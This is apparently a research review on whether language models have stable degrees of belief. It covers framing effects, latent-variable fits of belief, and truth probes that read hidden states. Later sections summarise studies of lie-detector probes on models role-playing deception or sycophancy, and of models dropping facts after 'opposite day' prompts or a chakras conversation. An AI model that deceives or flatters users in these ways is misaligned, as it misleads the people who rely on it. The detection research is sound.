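Some models, such as the decision model Jev, return a probability for each option. On the original problem, loss wording raised Jev's probability for the gamble by 34 points. Judging by the confidence scores that Imperatrice and colleagues report, it rose from about 5% to about 40%. Both figures describe how strongly Jev favours the gamble as an answer, not how likely the gamble is to succeed, though they can look like a direct measure of belief.

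In the dropout case, an adviser's credence can differ greatly from the probability that the adviser chooses support. An adviser with a credence of 0.30 should almost always offer support if the threshold is 0.091, and almost never if it is 0.50. An adviser whose credence is exactly at the threshold might choose support half the time, whether that credence is 0.09 or 0.90.

Choice probabilities matter in practice even when the preferred option stays the same. Imperatrice and colleagues describe customer-service software that acts automatically when Jev gives an option at least 80% and otherwise refers the request to a person. A fall from 83% to 77% would therefore send the customer's request to a person.

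### Stated reasons

*Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making* (Freedman and Toni, 2026) gives a reason to distrust models' own reports of whether wording influenced them, which might otherwise seem an easier way to find out where a frame acts. Freedman and Toni had models choose between pairs of options, such as two drugs rated low, medium or high for efficacy, safety, adherence and durability, and name the attribute that mattered most. They also fitted a statistical model to each language model's earlier choices to estimate how much weight the language model gave each attribute.

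The fitted model predicted 80% of new choices, but its most important attribute matched the one the language model named only 61% of the time. Some of these disagreements were close calls between two attributes. But in 314 of the disagreements, Freedman and Toni removed one attribute at a time from the description. Removing the fitted model's top attribute changed the choice in 59% of cases, while removing the one the language model had named changed it in 36%. These choices concern priorities rather than credences, but a language model that misidentifies which attribute decided its choice could also be wrong when it denies that the word "fail" made a difference.

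### Whether wording also affects the stated probability

The two-step design treats the stated probability as a report of the model's credence. If the payoffs or the wording affect the report itself, the stated probability may fall from 0.30 to 0.08 while the underlying estimate stays at 0.30. For example, a model that has already decided to hold back might give a low probability because it fits that choice.

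*Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (2026) makes it a serious possibility that framing can change a model's decision and stated confidence without changing its internal estimate of the facts. It tested how well models' stated confidence predicted whether their answers to factual questions were correct, and whether they chose to answer at all. On a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect, the confidence Gemma 4 31B expressed in words scored 0.52 for correctness and 0.94 for the decision to answer.

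The social setting may also matter. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) compared the confidence that debating models announced with their private reasoning. Where the reasoning included a number, it differed from the announced confidence slightly more often when the models' bets were public (about 20% of cases) than in ordinary debates (about 18%).

Results for more capable models are more reassuring. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* repeated its probability question, adding that the answer would be scored with a squared-error rule, which rewards honest reporting. Answers from GPT-5 and DeepSeek-R1 changed about as much as they did when the same prompt was repeated, while Llama 4 Scout's changed substantially more. In their study of revealed preferences, Yamin and colleagues also asked for probabilities after stating the costs of each error. Estimates of the models'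 priorities were very similar whether they used these probabilities or the originals. Neither check compared gain wording with loss wording, and some probabilities may have changed even though the estimates of priorities were similar.

The first question in the October experiment is itself framed, because it asks how likely the student is to drop out. Asking how likely the student is to finish the degree might produce a different estimate. If a model gave a 0.30 chance of dropping out and a 0.60 chance of finishing, the second answer would imply a 0.40 chance of dropping out. With a threshold of 0.35, the two answers would lead to opposite decisions even though neither question mentioned payoffs. A fuller experiment would ask for the probability in both wordings, with and without payoffs, and present the decision in both wordings. If the frame affects only the decision, all four probabilities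 should imply the same chance of dropping out, and only the choices should differ.

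## Whether one degree of belief predicts answers across frames

If a model has a single credence about a patient, that credence should affect the probability the model states, the tests it recommends and the bets it accepts, so some of these answers should help predict the others. Smolin and Wilder tested this on nine language models. They assumed that one number per case represented the model's belief, inferred that number from some of the model's answers, and measured how well it predicted the rest.

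### One hidden number per case

Statisticians call such a number a latent variable, because nobody observes it directly and they have to infer it from things they can observe. Smolin and Wilder write it as z. It lies between 0 and 1, and for a patient who may have kidney disease, they interpret it as the model's degree of belief that the patient has it. Each patient has one z, and each prompt has its own rule for turning z into an answer. For decisions with two options, the rule is

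logit Pr(action) = α + β logit(z),

where logit(z) is ln(z / (1 − z)), the natural logarithm of the odds. Smolin and Wilder fitted α and β separately for each prompt and used the same values for every patient. The language model is equally likely to act or hold back when the right-hand side is zero, which happens when logit(z) = −α/β. The value of z at that point is the prompt's implied threshold. The slope β sets how sharply choices change around it. If β is large, the model nearly always acts above the threshold and almost never below it, and if β is close to zero, its choices barely depend on z.

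When a prompt asks for a probability, the formula assumes that the answers scatter around an average of z. This assumption puts z on the probability scale. Without it, z could be any score that ranked the patients correctly.

Smolin and Wilder also require β to be positive, so that a higher z always makes the action more likely. The actions in their prompts, such as screening a patient, make more sense when the event is real, so an agent acting on its beliefs should take these actions more often as its belief in the event gets stronger. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* proves that this holds for any agent that at least roughly maximises expected utility, whatever its utilities are.

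Without restrictions of this kind, the test would be too easy to pass, because a single number with enough decimal places can encode any list of answers. For example, 0.1011 could stand for "yes, no, yes, yes". Similarly, Wilder argues in *Do LLMs have beliefs* that a system can be perfectly predictable without having beliefs.

### A shift in threshold with the same z

Suppose z is 0.25 for a patient, so logit(z) is about −1.10. The model gets two prompts about whether to act, both of which imply a threshold of 20%. In one, a missed case is four times as bad as a false alarm. In the other, the model is offered a bet that gains 4 points if the patient has the disease and loses 1 point otherwise.

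Say β is 4 for both prompts. With the cost wording, the model follows the instruction and its implied threshold is 0.20, which makes α equal to 5.55. With the bet, it holds out for a probability of one third, which makes α equal to 2.77. Then

cost wording: 5.55 − 4 × 1.10 = 1.15, so Pr(action) = 0.76

bet wording: 2.77 − 4 × 1.10 = −1.63, so Pr(action) = 0.16.

The model acts in 76% of runs under one wording and 16% under the other, although z is 0.25 in both.

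As with the ten patients and their moving cut-off, the same percentages would result if the threshold stayed at 0.20 and the bet wording halved the model's estimated odds of disease. In the formula, multiplying everyone's odds by a constant has the same effect as changing α, so the threshold shift that Smolin and Wilder report could instead be a uniform shift in the credence.

### Patients, werewolves and survey experiments

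The study covers three subjects, with 500 cases in each. The first is kidney disease, with patient profiles such as that of a 70-year-old man with no hypertension, diabetes or history of heart disease.

The second subject is Werewolf, a party game in which the villagers try to work out which players are secretly werewolves. The model reads a transcript of one player's view of a game between AI systems and judges whether another player is a werewolf. In one case, the game has just begun and two of the six other surviving players are werewolves, so before anyone says anything revealing, each of the six has a one in three chance of being a werewolf.

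In the third set, the model forecasts the results of social science experiments. One experiment had people read a news story about either a rising stock market or a ranking of mobile networks, then say how blue-collar workers had fared over the past year. The model judges whether the average answer was higher in the group that read the stock market story.

Each case comes with 16 prompts. Three ask how likely the event is: as a number, on a five-point scale from "very unlikely" to "very likely", and as a choice between five ranges. One asks for a decision without mentioning costs or a threshold. The other 12 ask for decisions in three framings, at four levels each:

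| r | Threshold framing: act if the probability is at least | Error-cost framing: a miss costs this many times as much as a false alarm | Betting framing: points gained if the event is real, or lost if not |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 33.3% | 2 | 2 or 1 |
| 4 | 20% | 4 | 4 or 1 |
| 9 | 10% | 9 | 9 or 1 |
| 19 | 5% | 19 | 19 or 1 |

For anyone who maximises expected value, all three prompts in a row set the same decision threshold, t = 1/(r + 1).

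### How well the number predicted the answers

Smolin and Wilder fitted the formula to about two thirds of the cases and tested it on others. For each new case, they inferred z from the three likelihood answers and used it to predict the 13 decisions, then inferred z again from the decisions and used it to predict the likelihood answers. They scored the predictions mainly by concordance, the share of pairs of cases with different answers that the predictions put in the right order. For example, if a model recommends screening one patient but not another, the predictions should give the first patient the higher chance of a recommendation. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ordering scores 1.

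For the most capable models, concordance was between 0.8 and 0.95, and the predictions explained roughly 60% to 90% of the variation in answers. The less capable models scored much lower. Their chance of acting rose only weakly and noisily with z, while the most capable models behaved more as if they had a fixed cut-off.

These scores are weak evidence about framing, because each prompt has its own α. If a model required twice the usual odds whenever a question mentioned a bet, α would account for the difference, and the patients would stay in the same order. A model could therefore score 0.95 despite a large framing gap.

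A stricter test removes this freedom by using the same α and β for every framing and putting the instructed threshold t into the formula:

logit Pr(action) = α + β [logit(z) − logit(t)].

Smolin and Wilder fitted this version to two of the framings and used it to predict decisions in the third. For the most capable models, it ordered the decisions almost perfectly and explained around 60% to 80% of the variation, even when the subject was also new. For example, the formula could be fitted to thresholds and error costs in two subjects and then predict bets in another. Its predictions were significantly worse for the less capable models, whose responses depended more on the framing.

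Smolin and Wilder plotted the implied thresholds of three models against the thresholds they had told the models to use. GPT-5.6 Terra, the strongest of the three, came closest to following the instructions. Qwen3 32B and Gemma 3 4B were further off, and their thresholds differed systematically between framings that should have been equivalent. Weaker models often needed a higher probability to act when the action was a bet. These effects largely disappeared in the strongest models. The instructed thresholds never went above one third, so the experiment doesn't show whether the strongest models would also follow an instruction to act only above, say, 70%.

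Smolin and Wilder point out that the higher thresholds for bets could reflect risk aversion rather than mistakes. *Diagnosing and Improving Probabilistic Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2026) describes related work in which models tended to use their own preferences instead of the ones users specified.

Smolin and Wilder also compared predictions based on a single stated probability with predictions based on all the other answers, counting only the improvement over chance (a concordance of 0.50). For example, if the stated probability gave a concordance of 0.87 and the other answers gave 0.90, the stated probability would retain 0.37/0.40, or about 93%, of the predictive performance. It retained more than 90% in the best models but was significantly less informative in weak ones.

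This result makes it less likely that a capable model's stated probability is just a plausible reply unconnected to its decisions. *Still no lie detector for LLMs* raises that worry, arguing that a model asked about its beliefs probably doesn't look up and decode an internal record. Whatever produces the number also appears to guide the model's choices on these questions, though the result doesn't show that the model looks up such a record. The connection may be weaker when a model has to decide whether to trust its own answer, since Wang and colleagues found that models kept answering questions despite severe penalties for mistakes.

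### Agreement without a shared belief

If 16 nurses trained from the same textbook and each answered one of the 16 prompts for all 500 patients, without speaking to the others, their answers would agree closely because they would all know that older patients with diabetes are more likely to have kidney disease. A single z per patient would predict the answers well, even though the nurses had formed 16 separate beliefs about each patient. The same could be true of a language model that answers each prompt in a new conversation. The patient's profile and the model's training could make its answers agree without any estimate persisting from one conversation to the next.

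Psychologists face a similar problem with latent variables such as intelligence. In *The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables*, Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden argue that a well-fitting model doesn't prove that its latent variable exists. They cite a demonstration in which people tossed coins and the results, treated as answers to test questions, perfectly fitted a standard model of ability. Coin tosses would fail Smolin and Wilder's stricter test, because one toss doesn't help to predict another. But Borsboom and colleagues also argue that models of differences between people show very little about what happens inside any one person. Similarly, a z that explains why a model treats two patients differently may not correspond to any step in how the model reaches an answer about either of them.

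Van Bork, Wijsen and Rhemtulla (2017), in *Toward a Causal Interpretation of the Common Factor Model*, explain that different causal structures can produce identical correlations, so researchers can tell them apart only by intervening, not by collecting more data of the same kind. Here, the patient's profile might lead to one estimate that produces all 16 answers, or it might lead to each answer separately. To distinguish these possibilities, researchers would have to change the estimate while keeping the profile the same.

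A formula with no hidden belief might predict the answers nearly as well as z does. Freedman and Toni predicted models' choices between drugs from the ratings in the prompt, and a similar formula could predict screening decisions from age, diabetes and blood pressure. Smolin and Wilder do not report how z compares with such a formula. If z predicted answers better than the best formula based on the profile alone, that would be evidence that z captured something about the model's own estimate, including its mistakes.

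### Branching after the reasoning

Smolin and Wilder's last experiment comes closer to an intervention. They asked two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, to reason about how likely an event was, without telling them to settle on a number. For each of 30 cases per subject, they sampled five separate pieces of reasoning, then continued each one five times with a request for a probability. This gave 750 answers per model and subject (30 × 5 × 5).

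A model might answer around 0.30 when its reasoning focuses on the patient's age and around 0.15 when it focuses on the absence of diabetes. The patient's profile is the same in both cases, so the evidence about the patient can't explain the difference.

About half of the variation in the stated probabilities for a given case lay between branches, and the rest lay between repeated answers within the same branch. This is a proportion and does not measure how much the answers varied. If the branch averages had a standard deviation of 0.05 and the answers within each branch also had one of 0.05, the share between branches would be

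0.05² / (0.05² + 0.05²) = 0.5.

It would be the same if both standard deviations were 0.20, but that much variation would matter far more to a patient. More capable models may also vary less. *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) reports that frontier models rarely contradicted themselves when researchers repeated questions chosen so that ambiguity or indifference couldn't explain a contradiction.

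In a larger version, Smolin and Wilder sampled 20 pieces of reasoning per case and followed each one with all 16 prompts. They predicted a model's answers after one piece of reasoning from either its other answers after the same reasoning or its answers after a different piece of reasoning about the same case. Answers that followed the same reasoning generally gave better predictions, sometimes by a wide margin. Reasoning that made a model more likely to give a high probability also tended to make it more likely to choose the matching decisions.

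Within a single case, the model's probabilities and decisions changed together even though the profile stayed constant. This partly answers the objection that the answers agree only because they respond to the same evidence. Answers from a different branch also remained useful for prediction, which suggests that conversations with the same model start from similar estimates even when the reasoning differs.

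However, the answers in a branch share the written reasoning as well as the profile. If the text says that the patient's risk is low, every later answer can draw on that sentence, which would make the answers agree more closely. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, points out that a standard language model's internal state depends entirely on its fixed weights and the tokens it has processed so far. Two branches are therefore in the same state until the software draws different words. Any difference in belief between them has to begin with those words, though the model may then compute an estimate that never appears in the text.

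*The Belief-Action Gap in Language Model Agents* (2026) also tested the effect of written reasoning, using models that moved through simple worlds described in text. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the model's action followed the transplanted reasoning.

Shkolnikov applies the same argument to the guessing games in *Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs*, where researchers copied the conversation after each turn and asked the model in the copy which target it had secretly chosen. GPT-4o's answer changed in 43% of turns when the target was a number. Shkolnikov objects that the question changes the model's state, so the reply shows which target the model favours at that moment, not whether it had chosen one earlier. Consistent answers are no better evidence of a choice. *The Topological Trouble With Transformers* (2026) notes that a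 model can reply "higher" or "lower" without ever picking a number, as long as each reply fits the previous ones. Similarly, a model can estimate the risk of kidney disease afresh from the profile each time, so agreement between its answers requires only a stable way of estimating risk, not a stored estimate.

### Only one side of each outcome

Smolin and Wilder's prompts vary the form of the decision but never describe the outcome from the opposite side. The medical prompts are all about having kidney disease, never about being free of it. Their finding of almost no framing effects in the strongest models therefore doesn't contradict the large gaps between gain and loss wording that Chandramouli and Gernand found in other models.

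The omission could completely hide a framing effect. Suppose a model has a credence of 0.20 in kidney disease but overestimates whichever outcome the question names by 0.05. Its answers to every prompt in the study would fit a z of 0.25, and only a question about being healthy would reveal the bias.

The main factor behind a model's answers may also reflect something other than what researchers think it measures. In *The Shared Latent Structure of LLM Psychometric Responses*, Plisiecki, Siudaj and colleagues (2026) gave 45 psychological questionnaires to 50 models and found that one component accounted for 47% of the variation in scores. That component partly reflected answering habits, such as a preference for socially desirable responses. There is better evidence that Smolin and Wilder's z is a belief, because it predicts decisions in new framings at the thresholds the instructions imply.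 The evidence would be stronger if z also predicted answers to prompts that ask about the absence of the disease.

### Consequences for the competing views

In the most capable models, a single estimate mattered more than the wording, at least across these framings. This counts against the no-credence view. A defender of that view can reply that every prompt asked for reasoning before the answer, so a model could have written down a new estimate each time and compared it with the threshold. But if the new estimates agree across prompts, the model must be drawing on something that stays the same, even if it stores no number. The no-credence view is stronger for weak models, whose answers were much harder to predict from one another.

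Weaker models also provide some of the best evidence for the distortion view. Their actions rose with the same z in every framing, but at different thresholds. Smolin and Wilder suggest that such models can have degrees of belief without holding them directly as probabilities. A model might reliably judge one patient to be at higher risk than another, but use mismatched scales when it turns that judgement into numbers, screening decisions and bets.

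There is less support for the idea that a model has separate credences for separate framings. Smolin and Wilder gave each case two hidden numbers instead of one, which should have improved the predictions if models used one credence for bets and another for screening decisions. The predictions were almost identical to those from one number across all nine models and three subjects. This does not rule out separate credences for success and failure, since they never asked the models about both.

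The betting results are also consistent with the view that frames carry information. Someone who offers 19 to 1 on an event usually thinks it unlikely, whereas someone who calls a missed diagnosis 19 times worse than a false alarm is describing only the stakes. A model that had learned this from human text might reasonably lower its estimate of the event's probability when offered the bet, and the change would appear in the formula as a higher threshold.

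## Whether truth signals inside a model survive changes of wording

The number z that Smolin and Wilder inferred from models' answers may not correspond to anything the models compute. To check, researchers can search a model's hidden states for a signal of which statements the model treats as true, then test whether that signal stays the same when the wording changes. Most of this work uses statements that are plainly true or false, such as "Tripoli is a city in Libya", rather than uncertain ones, such as "this treatment will work".

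### How to build and test a truth probe

A researcher building a truth probe usually saves the hidden state from the end of each labelled statement. Levinstein and Herrmann (2023), in *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, explain that information in these models flows only forward through the text. When a model processes "The earth is round", its hidden state at "round" can draw on the whole sentence, while its state at "The" can't depend on later words.

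The researcher also has to choose a layer. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, compared the distance between the true and false groups at each layer with the scatter inside each group, and used the layer where this ratio was highest. A linear probe then turns the hidden state h into a number between 0 and 1:

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(w·h + b)).

Here w·h is a weighted sum of the numbers in h, and training adjusts the weights w and the constant b until p is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. Suppose hidden states have only two numbers, w is (2, −1) and b is 0. A statement with the state (1.5, 0.5) has a sum of 2.5 and a p of 0.92, while one with the state (−0.5, 1) has a sum of −2 and a p of 0.12. The weights define a direction in the space of hidden states, and p is higher for statements whose states lie further along it.

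The probe's accuracy on its own training statements means little, so researchers test it on other statements, preferably about a different subject. They often measure its performance with AUC, which works like the concordance score in Smolin and Wilder's study but compares true statements with false ones. An AUC below 0.5 means that the probe tends to rank false statements above true ones.

A model's hidden states contain thousands of numbers, so a probe might find a pattern in almost anything. To check this, Bao and colleagues replaced the weights of Llama 3.1 8B with random ones. Four kinds of probe scored between 0.50 and 0.58 on the randomized model and 1.00 on the real one. The probes therefore found something the model learned in training, though not necessarily truth.

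### Early probes and the word "not"

In 2022, Burns and colleagues published an influential method that trains a probe without labels. The probe learns to give a statement and its negation different probabilities that sum to 1. In 2023, Azaria and Mitchell trained small neural networks on 6,084 labelled statements about six subjects, testing each network on a subject left out of its training. Marks and Tegmark, also in 2023, took the direction from the average hidden state of false statements to the average for true ones. Bao and colleagues note that Marks and Tegmark also intervened along this direction and found that doing so strongly affected the model's output.

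Levinstein and Herrmann rebuilt the first two methods on a larger model, LLaMA 30B. Probes like Azaria and Mitchell's showed the weakness with negation described earlier. They were 81% to 83% accurate on scientific facts, a subject they had not been trained on, but only 37% to 41% accurate on negated versions of the same facts, which is worse than guessing. When Levinstein and Herrmann added the original facts and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data, accuracy on the negated facts rose only to between 53% and 60%.

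The method without labels did no better. Its accuracy was between 50% and 57%, and 50% is the lowest possible score. At the model's last layer, the probe gave affirmative statements an average probability of 0.97 and negated ones 0.04, although about half of each group were true. The probe had met its training objective by detecting the negation.

Levinstein and Herrmann argue that a probe can track many properties that coincide with truth in a limited set of examples. It might detect that a sentence is true and contains no negation, or that most people believe it. More varied examples rule out some of these properties but not others, because researchers can only use statements they can label with confidence.

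A loss frame often negates a gain frame, as in the question about investing in a friend's startup, so a probe that handles negation badly can make a model's beliefs look sensitive to framing. Suppose a model's credence that a treatment will work is 0.65. A probe trained on affirmative statements gives 0.65 for "the treatment will work" and should give 0.35 for "the treatment will not work". If it gives 0.60 for the negated statement instead, a researcher could wrongly conclude that loss wording had cut the model's credence in success to 0.40.

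Loss frames also use words such as "fail" and "die", so a probe that handles "not" correctly could still make errors on these frames. *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis* (2026) uses more varied examples to train and test probes. Its counterparts to "Water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen" include "Water contains no hydrogen atoms" and "Water is composed of nitrogen and carbon".

### Whether the probe or the model is at fault

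Bao and colleagues attribute the failure on negation to the models. They trained probes on affirmative statements about six subjects and tested them on the negated versions. The probes failed on every subject in Llama 2 7B, but succeeded on four in Llama 3.1 8B, five in Llama 3.1 70B, and all six in the version of the 70B model trained to follow instructions. The choice of probe made little difference in the better models. If more capable models represent truth the same way in affirmative and negated statements, Levinstein and Herrmann's result may apply mainly to older models. However, Bao and colleagues counted any AUC above 0.5 as a success, so a probe only slightly better than chance would qualify.

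Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025), in *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, conclude instead that the information was present all along and that the earlier probes did not generalize to negated statements. They trained a new probe on the negated statements, and it separated true from false as well as the original probe had on the affirmative ones.

The two results are compatible, because a model could mark truth along one direction in affirmative sentences and along another in negated ones. A probe trained afresh on each kind would succeed, but a probe trained on only one would fail on the other. Such a model would have the information it needs under either wording but lack the common signal that Herrmann and Levinstein's uniformity standard for beliefs requires. To find out whether a credence survives reframing, a researcher has to train the probe under one frame and test it under the other without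 retraining.

Other changes of wording disrupted truth signals more. Haller and colleagues altered statements by adding typos or stray punctuation, inverting the word order in the style of the *Star Wars* character Yoda, or translating them into French and Spanish, then trained over 2,000 probes on ten models. In Llama 3.1 8B, probes scored at least 0.96 on the original simple statements, and their scores fell as the model assigned lower probability to the altered text. They fell about as steeply on exam questions that the model could answer correctly. Llama 3.1 70B, the largest model compared, was the least robust.

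Gain and loss wordings are both ordinary English, so unfamiliar text is unlikely to explain much of a framing effect. But translation lowered the scores considerably even though the translated text was no harder for the models to predict. Milder rewording can also make a probe fail. *Linear Separability of Activation Representations after Supervised Fine-Tuning on Incorrect Responses* (2026) examined an "honesty" direction in five models that had been given extra training on wrong answers. The direction scored at least 0.9997 on questions in their original form and between 0.52 and 0.59 on paraphrases. This kind of training is unusual, but the result shows that a nearly perfect score on held-out questions can depend almost entirely on their phrasing.

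### A factuality direction that reverses

The tests so far changed the statement. In *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation*, Lampinen, Li and colleagues (2026) instead kept the questions the same and changed what came before them. They asked Gemma 3 27B yes-or-no questions such as "Can sound travel through the vacuum of space?", supplied each possible answer in turn, and saved the hidden state at the word "Yes" or "No". In these states, they fitted a direction that separated factual answers from non-factual ones.

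To measure how well the direction worked, they subtracted the non-factual answer's score from the factual answer's score for each question and added up the differences. If the factual answer to one question scores 2.0 and the other −1.5, that question contributes 3.5. If the scores later become −1.0 and 1.0, it contributes −2.0. A negative total means that the direction now gives non-factual answers higher scores overall.

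With no earlier conversation, the direction cleanly separated factual answers from non-factual ones. Lampinen and colleagues then told the model that it was "opposite day", when it should answer every question with the opposite of the truth, and added two example questions with reversed answers. The direction reversed, and non-factual answers scored higher than factual ones. A direction they had fitted for ethical questions also reversed.

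Lampinen and colleagues suspected that the first direction represented which answer was appropriate, which is normally the factual one. They therefore fitted a new direction to questions from both ordinary and opposite-day prompts, so that it had to pick out factual answers in both. They tested it by replaying two longer conversations, produced by other systems, to Gemma as if it had taken part. In one, a model discusses its own consciousness, and in the other, a model describes the spiritual power of chakras and ends by calling itself a god.

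On general facts the new direction held up in both conversations, but on questions about the topic under discussion it reversed. Gemma's own answers changed in a similar way:

| Questions | Correct with no conversation | On opposite day | After the consciousness conversation | After the chakras conversation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General facts | 99% | 12% | 95% | 95% |
| The model's identity | 90% | 27% | 87% | 63% |
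| Consciousness | 86% | 46% | 36% | not reported |
| Chakras | 78% | not reported | not reported | 0% |

A live conversation with Gemma about consciousness had much the same effect as the replayed one. The 12-billion-parameter version showed similar but weaker changes, and the 4-billion version showed little change. Opposite day also reversed the direction in Qwen3 14B, although it answered the harder questions too poorly for the longer tests.

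The reversal also changes the effect of interventions. Lampinen and colleagues found another direction, just before the model answers, that pushed it towards "yes" when there was no earlier conversation. After the chakras conversation, the same push made it answer "no" more often, though after the consciousness conversation the effect was still roughly as expected.

### Belief, role or the wrong direction

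These results could mean that the conversation changed what the model believed. The internal signal shifted for the disputed claims but not for general facts, and the model's answers shifted too, as they would if the model had changed its mind. But Lampinen and colleagues also replayed an argument between two copies of a model, one claiming to be conscious and the other denying it, and the signal switched back and forth as the speaker changed. People don't usually reverse a belief each time someone else speaks. Adding one exchange to the chakras conversation, in which the model criticised its earlier replies, also moved the signal part of the way back.

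Lampinen and colleagues prefer to say that the model was representing a role. That would explain the switching and why scripts written by other systems worked as well as the model's own words. It also fits their finding that stories had much less effect. After Gemma apparently wrote a science-fiction story about a civilisation inside the sun, its signal for related facts barely changed, perhaps because a storyteller doesn't have to endorse the story. Someone who thinks that personas hold beliefs could accept all of this and add that the character believes in chakras while it is active. The role interpretation is an alternative to the claim that the underlying model changed its beliefs, but it leaves open whether the character has beliefs.

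Another possibility is that the direction represented what the current speaker would sincerely assert, rather than what is true. Such a direction would survive opposite day, when everyone knows that the answers are insincere, and would reverse when the speaker becomes a believer in chakras. Fitting the direction to opposite-day prompts ruled out one alternative to truth but not this one. The experiments can't settle this question causally either, because Lampinen and colleagues read the main signal after the answer was already in the text. They also tested only a few conversations.

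If the direction only tracked the speaker, a separate truth signal might still exist elsewhere in the hidden states. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) provides some evidence for this. It tested probes on models playing characters who deny facts. A standard truth probe scored 0.63 and 0.61, close to chance. Reading the hidden state at the marker that ends the model's turn, instead of at the last word of the statement, raised both scores to 0.90. The hidden states therefore still differed between true and false answers during role-play, but the standard probe read them at the wrong position.

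Another approach is to measure the role directly. In *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?*, Mahadik and Skapars (2026) had Llama 3.2 3B answer questions as eight deceptive characters, such as a spin doctor, as seven honest ones, such as a fact checker, and in its default persona. They averaged the hidden states for each character and found the three directions along which these averages differed most. They did the same with flatterers and critics to study sycophancy, or telling users what they want to hear. They then trained probes on only a response's position along those three directions instead of its full hidden state.

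Across five deception datasets and five sycophancy datasets, the three-number probes usually did better than ordinary ones when trained and tested on different datasets, but sometimes did worse when trained and tested on the same one. This suggests that ordinary probes rely partly on quirks of their training data, and that a model's hidden states contain a more general signal of the character it is playing. Results for Llama 3 8B were broadly similar.

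These probes detect deceptive or flattering behaviour, not whether a statement is true, and Mahadik and Skapars did not compare gain with loss wording. Their method could still help interpret a framing effect. The role reading would gain support if loss wording moved a model towards the position of a more cautious character and the truth signal changed only when that happened. If the truth signal changed while the character stayed the same, the wording would have affected the signal in some other way.

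### New labels on the same hidden states

*Epistemic Familiarity is Associated With Belief Stability in Large Language Models* (Dies, Maynard and colleagues, 2025) appears to offer strong evidence that models can have a stable internal signal even when their answers are unstable. The researchers tested 21 open-weight models on statements about city locations, drug uses and word meanings. The statements included true, false and fictional ones, such as "The city of Bikini Bottom is located in the Pacific Ocean", as well as ones about invented places, such as "The city of Norminsk is located in Jamoates".

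In the behavioural test, Dies and colleagues put 100 fictional or invented statements at the start of a prompt, then asked the model whether a real statement was true, false or neither. The retraction rate is the share of true statements that a model accepted without the extra text but not with it. With invented statements, the median rate across models was 51% or 53% for cities, depending on how they constructed the names, and 49% or 67% for words. Fictional statements had less effect, with medians between 17% and 34% for those two subjects.

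Some of these retractions are reasonable. The retracted statements include the claim that a violin is a string, which the dataset counts as true. An answer of "neither" also counted as a retraction, and a model may be more likely to choose it after reading 100 sentences about places that don't exist. Even so, retraction rates around 50% show that the surrounding text strongly affected the models' answers.

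The internal retraction rates were far lower, at below 2% for cities, 4% for drugs and 8% for words. But the internal test did not expose the models to the 100 statements, so these rates don't show that the models kept their beliefs while their answers went wrong, as the distortion view would predict. Dies and colleagues ran each statement through the model by itself, then retrained the probe with the invented statements labeled as true. The hidden state h for "The city of Surat is located in India" was therefore identical before and after, and only w and b in the formula for p could change.

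The test therefore measures how much the boundary around the true statements depends on which side of it the invented statements are placed. If true statements were scattered among false and invented ones, moving the invented ones across the boundary would make the probe stop classifying many true ones as true. The low rates show that true statements form a distinct group, well separated from the rest. The test can't show whether that group would stay intact when a model reads the text that changed its answers. To find out, a researcher would have to save the hidden states with the 100 statements in the prompt and apply the original probe to them. Lampinen and colleagues did something similar with their conversations, and the signal for the relevant topics reversed.

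### Knowledge that moves together

In *Do Correct Answers Have Stable Latent Knowledge Support?* (October 2026), Shi, Li and colleagues asked 16 models about 4,411 facts and mathematical problems, in 76,766 queries that varied the phrasing, format, surrounding text and language. For each query, they saved the hidden state just before the model began its answer and measured how far it had moved from the state for the original question.

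Most of the movement in the hidden states was a shift common to all the questions, such as the one caused by translating them into another language. Shi and colleagues estimated this shift from some questions and removed it from others, which eliminated 93% to 96% of the movement, measured as squared distance. They then scored each fact's stability as 1/(1 + d), where d is the remaining movement divided by the typical distance between two different facts of the same type. A fact scores 0.80 if its remaining movement is a quarter of that distance, and 0.50 if it is the full distance.

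The average score for facts in Qwen2.5 7B was 0.41, which corresponds to a d of more than 1. So even after the correction, a reworded question could be as far from its original as a different question. Stability still predicted accuracy to some extent. Among questions that Qwen2.5 7B first answered correctly, it got 83.8% of the more stable ones right when they were reworded, compared with 66.3% of the less stable ones. Larger models were not consistently more stable. From the 14-billion-parameter to the 32-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5, average accuracy rose from 78% to 81%, but the stability score fell from 0.55 to 0.48.

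Shi and colleagues also copied hidden states from original questions into the processing of reworded ones. Doing this in the last quarter of the layers recovered the correct answer 87% of the time, compared with 7% when the copied state came from a different question of the same type. Late hidden states therefore carry information specific to the answer. But one would expect this just before a model writes its answer, whether it has retrieved a lasting belief or just constructed the answer.

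Loss wording might shift the hidden states for every patient's case in the same direction while leaving the differences between patients intact. A probe fitted to gain wording would then misread all the loss cases, even though the model still ranked the patients in the same order. Removing the shared shift would correct the error. But if loss wording really lowered the model's credence in recovery by a similar amount for every patient, the correction could remove that change too. Smolin and Wilder's formula has the same ambiguity, since a uniform change in the odds looks exactly like a change in the threshold. Shi and colleagues did not use gain and loss frames, and their scores measure whether hidden states stay close together, not whether the model takes a statement to be true.

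### A truth signal is not yet a credence

Most of these truth probes output a number between 0 and 1, but nobody has shown that any of them recovers a degree of belief. A signal can separate truths from falsehoods without coming in degrees.

The probability that a probe outputs is the probe's own estimate, based on the labels in its training data. Suppose a model is completely certain of ten statements with similar hidden states, and three of them are false. A probe trained on many such statements would output about 0.70, because seven in ten are true. The probe would be well calibrated, since statements it scored at 0.70 would be true 70% of the time, but the model's credence in each would be 1. Calibrated probes are still useful for finding answers that are more likely to be correct. Bao and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B answer trivia questions, and 55% of its answers were correct. Among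 the answers that their probe scored above 0.5, 64% were correct.

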